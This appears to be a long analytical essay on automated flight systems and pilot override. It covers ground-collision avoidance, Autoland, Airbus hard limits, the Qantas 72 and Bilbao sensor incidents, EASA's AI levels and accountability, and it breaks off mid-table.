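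The US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot can interrupt the recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick.

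Its designers set three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Collision avoidance comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If the system pulled up during normal low flying, they would probably turn it off and lose its protection. It therefore waits to pull up until after an alert pilot would have acted.

In May 2016, a trainee flying from Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn. His aircraft dived from about 17,000 feet with its afterburner on while his instructor told him to recover. The system began to pull up below 9,000 feet, at more than 600 knots, and the trainee regained consciousness during the recovery. By 2019 the Air Force had credited the system with saving more than half a dozen pilots.

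These saves are good evidence for letting the system act without the pilot's consent, since an unconscious pilot cannot give it. They are much weaker evidence for removing the override, because the system saved these pilots with the override in place. The publicised figures count saves, so they are of little use for judging how often the system pulled up unnecessarily.

### Garmin's emergency landing system

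Garmin designed Autoland to land a light aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport, broadcasts its intentions by radio, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes Garmin confirming an emergency activation and a successful landing. According to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA also confirmed that an emergency landing system had activated and said that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. King Air Magazine reported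 that the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland ten months earlier.

Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reported that Garmin Autoland activated by itself after the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet. The two pilots on board were conscious and had no passengers. After some initial confusion, they chose to monitor the system instead of disengaging it because the flying conditions were complex. They had put on oxygen masks, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

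For most of the flight, two capable pilots supervised a system they had not asked to take over. The flight therefore didn't test Autoland with nobody able to fly, and one successful landing can't establish how reliable the system is. The automatic start was still useful, because people short of oxygen often don't notice that their judgement is failing. If Autoland had needed the pilots' approval, it would have relied on judgement that the loss of pressure could impair.

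### Hard and soft limits

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Some airliners have computers that help keep the aircraft within this range. The Boeing 777 has soft limits, which means the controls resist more strongly as the aircraft approaches the edge of the envelope, but the pilot can overcome the resistance and go past it. Airbus aircraft in their normal mode have hard limits, so the computers prevent the pilot from using the stick to command more than the permitted maximum.

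The limit on angle of attack is meant to prevent a stall. On an Airbus, it becomes active at an angle called AlphaProt, and the position of the sidestick then sets a target angle for the computers. The target is AlphaProt if the pilot releases the stick, and a higher maximum, AlphaMax, if the pilot pulls it fully back.

A hard limit helps most when the pilot needs the aircraft's maximum safe performance. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back without judging how close the wing is to stalling. A hard limit also helps when the crew is inattentive. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 that lost speed on approach to Paris in July 2012. The crew did not notice, and the protection activated. The flight ended without injury or damage.

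Supporters of soft limits point out that a pilot may have to damage the aircraft to save it. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew's recovery subjected it to more than five times the force of gravity, about twice its design limit. It landed with serious damage. A hard limit on load would have prevented the crew from pulling that hard, though nobody knows whether a gentler pull would have been enough.

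### Qantas flight 72

A hard limit is only as reliable as the data the computers receive. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send false values. The following account comes mainly from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011).

The flight control computers compared angle-of-attack readings from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the rest, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled almost every kind of error, but if a second false spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could treat it as valid.

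Two minutes after the fault began, the computers responded to a false spike by pushing the nose down. The captain told investigators that he pulled back on his sidestick and that the aircraft did not respond at first. The computers' nose-down command ended by itself in less than two seconds. The aircraft pitched to about 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet before the crew returned it to 37,000 feet. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the computers commanded a second, milder one.

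The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The crew could not rule out a third pitch-down, so they diverted to Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first.

An unrestricted override would probably not have prevented these injuries, because nobody could have recognised and countered the fault in time. The remedy had to be in the software, so Airbus redesigned how the computers process angle-of-attack data. The ATSB found that the aircraft's designers had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes in that data, and that the maker of the data unit had not identified the failure in its safety analysis. This was the only such accident in more than 28 million flight hours, so ordinary service experience would have given almost no warning.

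In a more recent case involving false data, EASA issued an emergency directive in November 2025 after an A320 pitched down without a command from its crew. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost little altitude. EASA named a malfunctioning flight control computer as a possible contributing factor, according to AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) reports that operators had to replace certain computers before the next flight because intense solar radiation could corrupt the computers' data.

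### The A321 near Bilbao

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 carrying 109 people had a slower and more unusual failure after leaving Bilbao. The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, includes Airbus's analysis of the recorded data.

As the aircraft climbed, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same value, about 4.5 degrees. The computers compared all three readings and eventually rejected the working sensor because it differed from the two frozen ones.

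The frozen reading was harmless until the aircraft gained speed. AlphaProt falls as an aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound, and by 08:03 it had dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. With the autopilot on, the protection would activate only when the reading was a full degree above AlphaProt. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot, the usual first step in overriding automation. This removed the one-degree margin, and the protection immediately pushed the nose down, which the crew then had to counteract.

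The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back over 15 seconds, but the rate of descent increased to 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the disconnection, he said the aircraft was barely responding, and the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The nose rose, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet lower than before.

Full back stick worked because the commander could still demand an angle above the frozen 4.5 degrees, so the computers raised the nose. As the speed rose further, AlphaMax also fell towards the frozen value. If it had dropped below 4.5 degrees, even full back stick would have commanded a lower nose. EASA later warned of this worst case, in which the pitch-down "cannot be stopped with backward sidestick inputs, even in the full aft position", as AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014)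 reported.

The commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The quick reference handbook had no procedure for this, so the crew exchanged text messages with maintenance staff on the ground. The crew first turned off the data unit connected to the only working sensor, which made no difference. At 08:59, on the technicians' suggestion, they turned off one of the units with a frozen sensor. The flight controls changed to a mode without this protection, and the commander could release the stick after about 54 minutes.

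The crew therefore had an override all along, but it was a switch for a data source, and they needed help from the ground to find it. A month later, Airbus told crews to turn off two of the three data units if this happened again, and EASA made the procedure mandatory. The FAA later required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors, and in 2019 it required new software or upgraded flight control computers.

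Blocked sensors can also prevent the protection from working when the crew needs it. In November 2008, an A320 crew carried out low-speed checks near Perpignan without knowing that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors. The crew lost control at a fairly low altitude, and all seven people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

### Where learned versions would fall on EASA's scale

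EASA has not classified machine-learning versions of these systems, but its definitions suggest how some might be classified. The main test is whether the pilot can intervene in every decision or action, as Level 2 requires.

| Learned version of | Can the pilot intervene in every action? | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advisory flown by the pilot | Yes, by not flying it | 1B |
| Autopilot that flies the advisory | Yes, by disconnecting it | 2A |
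| Soft limit | Yes, by using more force | 2A |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Yes, if conscious | 2A or 3B |
| Emergency landing system | Only if a pilot is able to fly | 3B |
| Hard limit | Not with the normal controls | Above Level 2 |

The two entries involving an incapacitated pilot are the most debatable. A system's level follows its highest capability. Autoland can land an aircraft with nobody able to supervise it, so it would be at Level 3B even on a flight like the one in Colorado, where two pilots watched it throughout. A company could argue for Level 2A because the pilot always has a button that cancels the action. That argument is stronger for an F-16-style system, which normally has a conscious pilot, although its best-known save involved an unconscious one.

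Hard limits do not fit the scale well. The pilot has full control within the limit and none beyond it, even after an alert, so Level 3A is a poor match too. In the Bilbao incident, the computers commanded a descent and the co-pilot's pull did not stop it. This weakens any claim a company might make that the limit is only a small part of flying the aircraft, which the pilot still directs. The data switches should not count as a usable means of intervening either if a crew can't be expected to find them in time.

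The developer of a learned hard limit would also have only EASA's draft Issue 03 as guidance. The ATSB judged that the Qantas pitch-down fitted the "hazardous" category, which normally requires assurance level B. EASA will not at first allow learned components at a level that strict, so for now it could not approve a learned model capable of causing a similar upset, whatever the model's AI level.

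### When a limit on override is justified

The case for limiting override is strongest in collision avoidance between aircraft, because a pilot who refuses an advisory also endangers the people in the other aircraft, who have no say in the decision and whose own crew may be following TCAS correctly. There is also very little time to discuss who is right. The SESAR model suggests that near-universal compliance would prevent many more collisions than better flying by pilots who already comply.

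The strongest argument for letting pilots override a computer is that it can act on false data without any sign that something is wrong, while the pilot has other evidence. The A321's computers calculated that the nose was too high, but the crew could see that the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The argument is stronger for a learned model, which can produce a wrong output with high confidence even when its sensors work properly.

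A system can avoid much of this conflict by acting without consent but yielding to a pilot who actively opposes it. It can still save the aircraft when the pilot is unconscious or inattentive, because such a pilot does not oppose it. The F-16 system, Autoland and Airbus's automatic TCAS response all work broadly this way. They do not protect against a pilot who firmly opposes a correct action, as might happen in a crossing climb. Only a hard limit could do that, and whether it would prevent more deaths than it caused depends on how often pilots are right to override a system and how often they are wrong.

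Hard limits may also be unavailable when a confused pilot needs them. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the computers turned off the stall protection after the airspeed readings became unreliable, and a pilot then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Keeping the protection on when the data are doubtful would prevent some stalls of this kind, but would risk more descents like the one near Bilbao.

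If a manufacturer chooses a hard limit, the crew should have a single, clearly labelled control that removes it, and should practise using it. The control could have a guard to prevent accidental or panicked use. This control could have spared the A321's commander most of an hour of pulling on the stick, though it would not have helped during the first two seconds on the Qantas flight.

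## Shared authority, reduced crews and accountability at Level 2B

A pilot using a Level 2B system can still intervene in every action, but the system may make some decisions that the pilot never checks. For example, Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system listens to the ground controller's taxi clearance and reads it back over the radio without waiting for a pilot's approval. According to EASA, this one automatic step leaves the crew with only partial authority, which would suggest Level 2B.

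Boeing's system still gets Level 2A because it matches that level in every other respect. The crew confirms the planned route before the aircraft moves, and the division of tasks stays the same throughout. According to the account, a system should get the level it most closely resembles, even if it has a few features of a higher one. That is hard to reconcile with EASA's general instruction to assume the higher level when in doubt. Treating a readback as minor is also odd, because pilots read clearances back so that the controller can catch a misunderstanding, and the crew can correct the system's version only after the controller has heard it.

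### What a collaborating system has to do

In addition to HF-04, on cross-checks, EASA has eight objectives for the abilities a Level 2B system needs. The cockpit examples in the table are illustrative.

| Objective | What the system should be able to do | Possible cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| HF-01 | Build its own representation of the situation | Combine data on weather, fuel, aircraft systems and the pilot's workload |
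| HF-02 | Reinforce the pilot's awareness | Show the fuel margin when the pilot is considering a delay |
| HF-03 | Support a shared awareness | Show that it expects one runway while the pilot prepares for another |
| HF-05 | In a complex but normal situation, argue for a better strategy and act on a rejection | Propose an earlier descent |
| HF-06 | In a complex abnormal situation, share the diagnosis, remedy and consequences, and process the pilot's arguments | Explain which functions a failed sensor has disabled |
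| HF-07 | Detect poor decisions under time pressure, alert the pilot and help | Warn a pilot who is continuing an unstable approach |
| HF-08 | Propose alternatives and support its position | Compare two diversion airports |
| HF-09 | Change the division of tasks, or accept a change | Take over the radio |

HF-03 and HF-07 can conflict. Under HF-03, the shared picture should reflect the pilot's, and the system should modify its own representation when the pilot asks. This makes sense if the pilot has seen something the sensors missed. But if the pilot has mistaken one runway for another, a system that adopts the pilot's version can no longer detect the mistake. A designer could avoid this by having the system follow the pilot's instruction while keeping the sensor data and displaying the disagreement.

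EASA includes HF-05 because people under a heavy workload can fixate on one solution and stop considering others. The system predicts the outcome of the pilot's plan, compares it with alternatives on measures such as time, workload and distance, and offers a better one. The pilot then has to weigh this proposal when they have the least attention to spare. EASA requires the system to act on a rejection but doesn't specify whether it may make the same proposal again a minute later. It should probably do so only if something relevant has changed.

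Detecting a pilot's poor decisions is harder still. EASA says a decision can be judged only against the information the pilot had and the goals the pilot was balancing. It also says a hurried decision need not be perfect if later ones can correct it. The system might recognise time pressure from the phase of flight, the rate at which the pilot operates the controls, or stress in the pilot's voice.

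Even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alerts, because poor decisions are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 hurried decisions are poor, a system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will give nine correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts will be right. For half to be right, it could flag no more than about 0.9% of sound decisions. Under HF-07, the damage is at least limited because the system's role is to alert and assist the pilot, with no power to overrule.

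Under HF-09, a pilot might assign radio communication to the system for the rest of the flight, or ask it to run a single check while the pilot talks to a controller. EASA's principle is that a task belongs to either the pilot or the system, never to both at once. In its descent example, the system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not interfere with the throttles.

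These tasks are assigned separately, but each affects the other through the aircraft's motion. If the pilot lowers the nose to gain speed, the system may reduce thrust or extend the airbrakes to hold the old speed. At Level 2B the pilot must still be able to intervene, so only an agreement with the system can keep the pilot from moving the throttles. Human pilots confirm such agreements aloud, with one saying "you have control" and the other answering "I have control". EASA wants both the pilot and the system to keep track of any reallocation of tasks but doesn't prescribe an equivalent exchange.

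EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives, and that the complexity of human-AI teams is not yet fully understood. When it published Issue 02, it had no compelling Level 2 product to use as an example, so a task force of its Scientific Committee devised a hypothetical one.

### Proxima, EASA's virtual co-pilot

Proxima is an imaginary Level 2B co-pilot for a large airliner with one human pilot. It talks in natural language and can configure the aircraft, enter routes in the flight management system, use the radio, and identify and manage failures. It also monitors the pilot. EASA's list of possible interfaces includes cameras that track the eyes and face, and sensors for sweat, grip strength, and heart and brain activity.

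EASA describes only an abnormal scenario in detail, but its list of tasks is enough to construct a normal one. In the table, the aircraft is approaching Frankfurt on autopilot when the controller changes the runway.

| Event | Who decides | Who acts | How the pilot regains the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller assigns a new runway | The pilot accepts it | Proxima reads the clearance back | The pilot transmits a correction |
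| The route no longer fits | Proxima selects the new arrival route | Proxima enters it | The pilot edits or deletes the entry |
| A tailwind makes the planned descent too late | The pilot, after Proxima proposes descending earlier | The autopilot, on the pilot's setting | The pilot selects another altitude |
| The aircraft needs to slow for landing | Proxima chooses when to extend each flap setting | Proxima moves the flaps and gear | The pilot moves the levers, and Proxima leaves them there |

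Proxima makes two of these four decisions itself. The pilot can probably catch an error in either, because the autopilot is flying and there is time to check the route and the flap setting.

In EASA's abnormal scenario, an aircraft flying from Paris to Frankfurt is descending through about 10,000 feet when its automatic flight control system fails. The pilot loses the autopilot and decides to fly by hand until landing. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot, and may start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or talk to the controller. The table shows one possible division of tasks that fits this description.

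| Event | Who decides | Who acts | How the pilot regains the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnects | Nobody; the failure forces the change | The pilot flies by hand | The pilot already has it |
| The crew must continue or divert | The pilot, though Proxima may argue for an alternative | The pilot | The pilot already has it |
| The pilot's workload rises | Proxima offers to take the radio, and the pilot agrees | Proxima talks to the controller | The pilot announces the change and transmits |
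| Flaps and gear are due | Proxima | Proxima | The pilot vetoes the step or takes a hand off the thrust levers to move them |
| Speed falls on final approach | The pilot, after an alert from Proxima | The pilot adds thrust or goes around | The pilot already has it |

The pilot can still take back any one task, but would struggle to take back several while flying by hand. If Proxima relied on the same faulty data as the autopilot and failed with it, the pilot would have to navigate, talk to the controller, configure the aircraft and diagnose the fault while flying. A human co-pilot is unlikely to stop working because of a failed sensor.

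EASA's scenario is clearly a sketch. Proxima monitors a "still functioning" autopilot after the autopilot has been lost, and Proxima's stated benefit, help with radio frequencies when the audio is poor, repeats the text of the earlier radio case.

A more basic problem is that the pilot may collapse. Proxima is supposed to detect incapacitation, but a Level 2B system needs a pilot who can oversee it. If Proxima flew on and landed with the pilot unconscious, it would be doing the same job that would put a machine-learning version of Garmin's Autoland at Level 3B. A Level 2B co-pilot alone therefore can't make a one-pilot airliner safe.

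### EASA's research on smaller crews

The idea of removing one pilot from the airliner cockpit predates Proxima. In 2017 Airbus and Dassault asked EASA to review whether it was feasible, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. EASA later included the question in an EU-funded research programme, citing technological progress, the development of autonomous unmanned aircraft and the needs of industry.

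The research covered two arrangements. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots handle take-off and landing, but one is alone at the controls for part of the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot could be alone for the entire flight. FLYER reported that a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the study. The risk assessment was published in June 2025 as Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

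AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that, with current cockpits, a level of safety equivalent to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". A different cockpit might change that conclusion, so it does not rule out single-pilot flight permanently. It is enough to stop an approval, though, because the burden of proof falls on those who want to remove the pilot.

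AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the absence of cross-checking among the risks that today's technology could not adequately reduce. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, also lists workload, security, and unmanaged threats that develop into errors.

Several of these hazards also make it harder to oversee AI. A drowsy pilot is less likely to notice a wrong action by the AI, and nobody else is there to notice the action or the drowsiness. The resting pilot can return, but may need time to wake up and understand the situation.

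A pilot's power to override the system is a security weakness when the pilot is the threat. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A Level 2 system that the pilot could override would not have stopped him. However, a system that could block such a pilot could also block one whose decision was correct.

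EASA had already become more cautious before the study ended. In its 2023 rulemaking plan, the agency aimed to allow extended minimum-crew operations safely. In January 2025 it replaced that aim with a study of "smart cockpit" technology, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, which drew on reporting by Politico. The change came after Florian Guillermet became executive director. Patrick Ky, who had led the agency for ten years, had openly supported reduced crews.

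After the report, EASA paused work on the rules. Before reconsidering them, it wants cockpits to have systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide autonomous backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Proxima was supposed to do the first two. The agency has given no timetable, and AFM quoted it as calling single-pilot operations "not foreseeable in the next decade".

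EASA's draft Issue 03 nevertheless covers operations with a remote or absent human. The two positions are compatible because the draft is not a rule and covers drones as well as airliners. Writing guidance for Level 3 doesn't commit the agency to a smaller airline crew.

### Manufacturers and pilots' associations

Airbus accepted the conclusions and said that, for the foreseeable future, they mean "having a well-rested and competent human pilot in command" of a robust system. It also said that pilots will remain at the heart of operations. Neither statement commits Airbus to two pilots, since a flight with one pilot on the flight deck would also have a pilot in command.

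According to Forbes BiH, supporters of smaller crews cite cost and the shortage of pilots. They also argue that little happens during a long cruise, and that crews have been shrinking since the 1950s, when an airliner could carry a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. That history supports their case less than it seems to, because the next reduction, unlike the earlier ones, would not leave at least two people who could check each other.

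Supporters also claim that letting one pilot sleep during the cruise would reduce fatigue. The German pilots' association, Vereinigung Cockpit, replied in 2022 that nobody had shown this. In Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, it argued that a lone pilot's workload rises sharply in a critical situation and that no system could replace an incapacitated pilot in the foreseeable future. It also rejected moving the second pilot to the ground, because the data link would be vulnerable to attack and delay, and the pilots would find it harder to build a common understanding.

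Fatigue is a serious problem even with two pilots. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8% of the 7,200 pilots surveyed in 2026 said they had experienced at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more willing to answer it, so the true share could be lower. The result can support either side of the debate over reduced crews, since better rest would help but a microsleep is much more dangerous when the other seat is empty.

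The European Cockpit Association called EASA's 2025 report a "reality check" but doubts that the matter is settled. Its president, Tanja Harter, had warned in January that the idea of one pilot in cruise had not been dropped and that manufacturers and some airlines would keep pressing for it. Pilots have jobs at stake and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but the pilots' point about incapacitation holds regardless, because neither Proxima nor any other Level 2 system solves that problem.

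### The dispute over treating AI as a teammate

EASA predicts that AI-based systems will soon become "teammates". It says human-AI teaming requires trust and may involve shared goals, roles and processes. In the same guidance, EASA uses the term "situation representation" for the machine's data to avoid personifying AI.

The FAA is more consistent. Its roadmap warns against personifying AI and asks the industry to treat it as a tool. Calling software a teammate could suggest that it has taken on part of the responsibility, which software cannot bear.

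Research gives some support to EASA's approach. In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They argued that members of a joint activity must be able to predict and direct each other, signal their status and intentions, and keep a common understanding. These are useful requirements for Proxima, since a pilot can't easily take a task back from a system without knowing what it is doing.

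An experiment that Nathan McNeese and colleagues published in 2018 shows how difficult this is. Teams of three operated a simulated drone, with an ordinary participant, a computer model or an experienced experimenter as the pilot. Teams with the model did as well as ordinary human teams on the overall mission but processed targets less efficiently. Teams with the experimenter did better than both on most measures. The model could therefore work as a team member, but it did not coordinate as well as a skilled person.

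In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should build powerful tools that people control instead of machines that imitate human partners, partly because computers have different abilities from people and can't take responsibility.

The word "team" may also change how people treat a machine's advice. In a 1996 experiment with 56 participants, Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon told some of them that they and a computer depended on each other as a team. These participants rated the computer's information more highly and conformed to it more. The experiment is old and did not involve pilots, but it suggests that describing a pilot and an AI system as a team could make the pilot less ready to reject the system's advice.

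EASA also warns that natural conversation can give users too much confidence in what a system can do, and objective HF-15 requires a talking system to provide information about its capabilities and limits. Objective ET-02 goes further and requires that a system bear "no risk" of creating over-reliance or emotional attachment. No designer could guarantee that for a system that talks with a lone pilot during an Atlantic crossing.

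The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, because predictability, clear handovers and a visible division of tasks are good design whether or not the AI is called a "teammate". The FAA has the better case on the word itself, since EASA could drop it and keep all eight objectives without losing anything that helps a pilot intervene.

### Who answers for a decision the pilot did not make

EASA states that at Level 2 the end user, here the pilot, "consistently remains accountable for the operations", even after a partial release of authority to the system, as happens at Level 2B. It considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice, and expects to need a new approach only at Level 3.

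The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger in this arrangement in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. This happens because control is spread among designers, managers, software and operators, while people still look for an individual at fault. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447.

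The argument fits the early response to the 737 MAX accidents. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. That was partly true, but the design made the fault hard to recognise and the procedure hard to carry out.

Elish's cases show that blame can move in this way, but not how often it does. An operator can still be at fault. A pilot who ignored a clear warning from Proxima for several minutes would deserve some of the blame, even if Boeing or Airbus had designed the system badly.

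EASA's word "unaffected" accurately describes the captain's legal duty, but it describes the captain's position poorly. EASA's best defence is that captains are already accountable for other people's decisions. Under the international rules of the air, the pilot-in-command is responsible for the operation of the aircraft "whether manipulating the controls or not", which includes a flight that the co-pilot is flying. But the co-pilot is trained, licensed and accountable too. If Proxima takes that seat, the captain keeps the old responsibility and loses the only other person on the flight deck who shared it.

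Manufacturer liability addresses a different part of Elish's argument, because pilots who are held accountable rarely pay the compensation. Under the Montreal Convention, passengers on international flights can claim up to a fixed amount from the airline for death or injury in an accident without proving negligence. The airline can then try to recover the money from others, including the manufacturer. In 2021 Boeing accepted sole liability for compensatory damages in American lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash.

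New EU product liability rules also treat software as a product and don't require the injured person to prove fault. They will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant still has to show a defect, which may be difficult if a learned model made one bad decision among thousands of good ones. Even if someone else compensates the families, a pilot can still lose a licence, a job or a reputation.

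After the Überlingen collision, the air traffic controller on duty suffered the worst of the blame before a court held others responsible. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the company that ran the control centre, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

A third reply comes from just culture, the principle that organisations should not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but should still act against gross negligence and wilful violations. EU law on reporting aviation incidents includes this principle, which could protect pilots who miss an AI error that most trained pilots would also miss. In the simulator trials with false fire warnings, for example, almost all the pilots shut down an engine, so it would be hard to call a pilot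 grossly negligent for doing the same.

Just culture has limits, because EU rules do not override national criminal law and staff have to trust their employers to apply the principle. In the 2026 fatigue survey, only 11.9% of pilots trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue. That figure doesn't measure trust in reporting about AI, but if an airline punished a pilot for admitting to a microsleep, that pilot would be reluctant to report approving a bad route from Proxima.

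Proxima's sensors would make trust even more important. EASA requires applicants to record the data needed to explain, after a flight, how a system behaved and interacted with the user (EXP-09), and to tell users what personal data the system records (ET-05). This record could clear a pilot by showing that Proxima was responsible for the task and gave no warning, but it could also show an investigator or an employer that the pilot's eyes had closed for four seconds.

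EASA says that some questions of accountability lie outside its remit. It addresses whether people harmed by a system have a means of redress by referring to its objectives on monitoring safety in service and adding protective layers (SA-03 and SRM-02). These may prevent some harm, but they don't help people who have already been harmed. Aviation professionals named accountability among their main concerns in an EASA survey and want clear rules on responsibility, according to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*. In September 2026, EASA suggested that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision "in the case of advanced automation", meaning Level 3.

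That question should start at Level 2B. EASA's claim is at least coherent at Levels 1 and 2A, because the pilot can in principle check every decision, though there may not realistically be time. At 2B it would be fairer to hold the pilot accountable for what the pilot still controls: whether to hand over a task, how to supervise it and how to respond to a warning. The manufacturer would be accountable for the decisions its system makes within the task, and the airline for the training and rest that oversight requires. To apply this division after an accident, investigators would need a record of whether the pilot or the system had control of each task at each moment, including any task handed over in the last few seconds.

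## How an applicant shows that oversight will work

A company that seeks approval for a Level 2 system claims that when the system makes an error, the crew will notice and correct it before it does harm. To test this claim, the company has to specify the error and how long the crew has to correct it.

Suppose an auto-taxi system like the one EASA studied with Boeing taxis at 15 knots, about 7.7 metres per second, and normally starts braking 40 metres before an obstacle. The aircraft needs 15 metres to stop. These figures are invented for illustration. A pilot who sees the obstacle from 60 metres away has almost six seconds to start braking, but can't tell that the system has missed it until the aircraft passes the usual braking point, which leaves little more than three seconds. The company can then test the claim that crews will brake within three seconds of the point where the system should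 have braked.

### The concept of operations and the hazard assessment

The three-second response is an assumption about the crew, so under EASA's objectives it belongs in the concept of operations (CO-04), where the regulator can challenge it. The applicant also has to document how pilots' input affected the design (CO-05).

According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the concept of operations or the operational domain. The paper proposes defining the domain in a table. A vague definition undermines oversight because it makes a trial easier to pass. A company that declares only "reduced visibility" could test its crews in light haze and then sell the system for use in fog.

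The safety assessment (SA-01) should then cover the crew's errors as well as the system's. For the auto-taxi system, it might include these cases:

| What goes wrong | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system errs and the crew has to correct it | The system misses a baggage cart | The share of crews who brake within three seconds |
| The crew misses the error | Both pilots are reading a checklist | The effects of a collision at taxi speed, and whether anything else would stop the aircraft |
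| The override works only partly | The pilot brakes but the system keeps adding thrust | Tests of what each control cancels |
| The crew overrides a correct action | A pilot brakes hard because the system has turned onto an unexpected but correct taxiway | How often this happens, and whether it injures anyone in the cabin |

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework that helps explain why a crew might miss an error. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an attentive pilot who can't prevent any harm does not count as effective oversight. They list five preconditions: the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, be able to act, and have an intervention that is feasible at that moment. On the taxiway, the cart has to be visible, and the pilot has to look up, realise that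 the aircraft will hit it, and be free to brake while there is still room to stop.

The framework also separates three kinds of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the human also has to recognise wrong outputs. In synergy, the human corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone. An applicant should say which kind it claims. A trial in which the system signals its own failure tests only handover, but a Level 2 pilot also needs to detect errors that the system doesn't flag.

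Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on air traffic control, hiring, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that in each case it clarified who was responsible for what and what technical and organisational support the overseers needed. In the hiring case, using it showed that responsibility could become diffuse between two overseers, which could also happen between two pilots. Air traffic control is the closest of the four to the flight deck, because controllers also work under time pressure. The benefit the researchers describe is better documentation of oversight, which would help a company prepare a trial, though the company would still need to run it.

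### What EASA asks for at each level

EASA adjusts its objectives according to the AI level and the assurance level. Depending on the assurance level, the applicant must meet an objective with independence (someone other than the developer checks the work), must simply meet it, or may decide whether to meet it. EASA notes that even a Level 1A system may therefore need extensive evidence if its assurance level is high.

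| Evidence | What EASA asks for in Issue 02 | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Roles, division of tasks, operating limits and assumptions | At 2B it must also cover tasks that change hands in flight |
| Hazard assessment | A safety assessment of every AI-based system | The rigour depends mainly on the assurance level |
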